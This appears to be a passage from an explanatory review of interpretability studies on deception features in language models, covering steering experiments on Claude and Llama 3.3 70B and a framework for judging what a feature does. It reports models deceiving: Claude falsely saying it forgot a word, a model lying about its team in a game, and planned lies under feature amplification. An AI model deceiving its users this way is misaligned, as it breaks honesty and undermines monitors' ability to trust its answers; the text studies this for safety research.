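In the last example, Claude was asked to forget a word. It claimed that it had, although a language model can't erase something from a conversation it is still reading. The feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When the researchers strengthened it, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget information on request. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

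Templeton and colleagues present this as a case study in detecting and correcting deception, but it also shows that a feature's effect is hard to predict from its correlations. The conflict feature was active before a false answer, so a monitor might reasonably treat its activity as a warning, but increasing that activity made the answer true. Perhaps the feature leads the model to discuss a difficulty openly once it is strong enough. It is also unclear whether the original answer was a lie or just a polite habit.

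These examples are striking, but they don't give rates. It would help to know how often Claude admits the truth when someone strengthens a randomly chosen feature by the same amount. *Which Words a Model Fears* used this kind of control for refusal and found that random shifts had almost no effect. The features were also set far outside their normal range. If a model lies when a feature is at five times its natural maximum, the feature can cause lying, but it may have no part in the lies the model tells on its own. Templeton and colleagues said they had not shown that any of the features were useful for safety.

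### Suppressing features during the game

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran the opposite test, trying to stop a model that was already lying. They used Llama 3.3 70B and a steering tool from the interpretability software company Goodfire. They renamed the teams Snails and Slugs to keep political associations out of the results. They adjusted more than 100 features, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", between −1 (fully suppressed) and +1 (the maximum).

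The model had the role of Slugmaster but kept claiming to be a Snail. Suppressing any one of the deception-related features didn't stop the lie, although suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. An appendix describes a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but also made the model much less coherent. Maximising a feature for "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts it normally answered honestly.

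The oddest exception was a feature named "articles and linking words in formal declarations". When set to its maximum, it made the model produce guilt-ridden admissions that resembled public apologies. Researchers who judged features only by their effects might have called this one "confession", but it concerns grammar, judging by the texts that activate it most strongly. Formal public apologies could contain many of these words. If so, the feature made the model write something like a formal apology, and the model told the truth because such documents contain admissions.

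DeLeeuw and colleagues emphasise two possible explanations for the failure to stop the lie. The features' labels may be wrong, or lying may depend on many features at once. They also suggest that the features responsible may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them breaks the model's play. This would fit the loss of coherence when they suppressed three features together.

The model may also compensate. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers disabled components of a language model and later components partly made up for the loss. If several mechanisms can each produce the same lie, blocking one has no visible effect, even if the model normally uses it. The game makes this more likely because the prompt instructs the model to win and strongly implies that lying is the way to do it.

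### Information that is present, used and given a role

Hu and colleagues compare this research with neuroscience and distinguish several claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that information is present in the activations, where an observer could read it. The second is that the system uses the information to produce its behaviour. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode the kind of object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person categorises it. As Weiskopf argued about brain scans, a decoder can succeed without explaining anything.

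The third claim is about the role the information plays. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a certain region of a finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. Suddenly silencing the region disturbs other parts of the brain that depend on it, so the first result alone would mislead researchers about what the region does.

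Applied to a feature named "deception", the claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The feature is active during lies and inactive during matched honest answers | The model may not use it |
| The model uses it | Changing the feature changes whether the model lies | The change may work by disrupting something else |
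| It helps the model decide to mislead | Changing it affects deception but leaves secrecy, role-play and fiction alone | Another role may predict the same pattern |

Steering is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researcher sets the feature and keeps the prompt fixed. In a correlational study, a threatening prompt might both activate a feature and make the model lie, so the two would be correlated even if the feature had no effect. When a researcher changes only the feature and the answer changes, the intervention must have caused the difference.

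But calling a feature "deception" adds a claim about its role, and features with different roles can lead to the same behaviour. Claude planned to lie when its secrecy feature was set to five times its maximum. That feature could have represented an intention to deceive, discretion, or the sort of spy story in which characters keep secrets, since any of these would make a plan to hide something more likely.

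Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component supposedly does and working out predictions that competing explanations don't share. For the secrecy feature, a researcher could give Claude confidential information and let it openly decline to answer questions about it. Strengthening the feature should produce more open refusals if it represents discretion, or false statements if it represents deception, even though Claude could decline. The researcher could then strengthen the feature while Claude writes a short story about an honest shopkeeper. If spies appeared in the story, the feature would probably relate more to a genre of fiction than to any intention to deceive the user.
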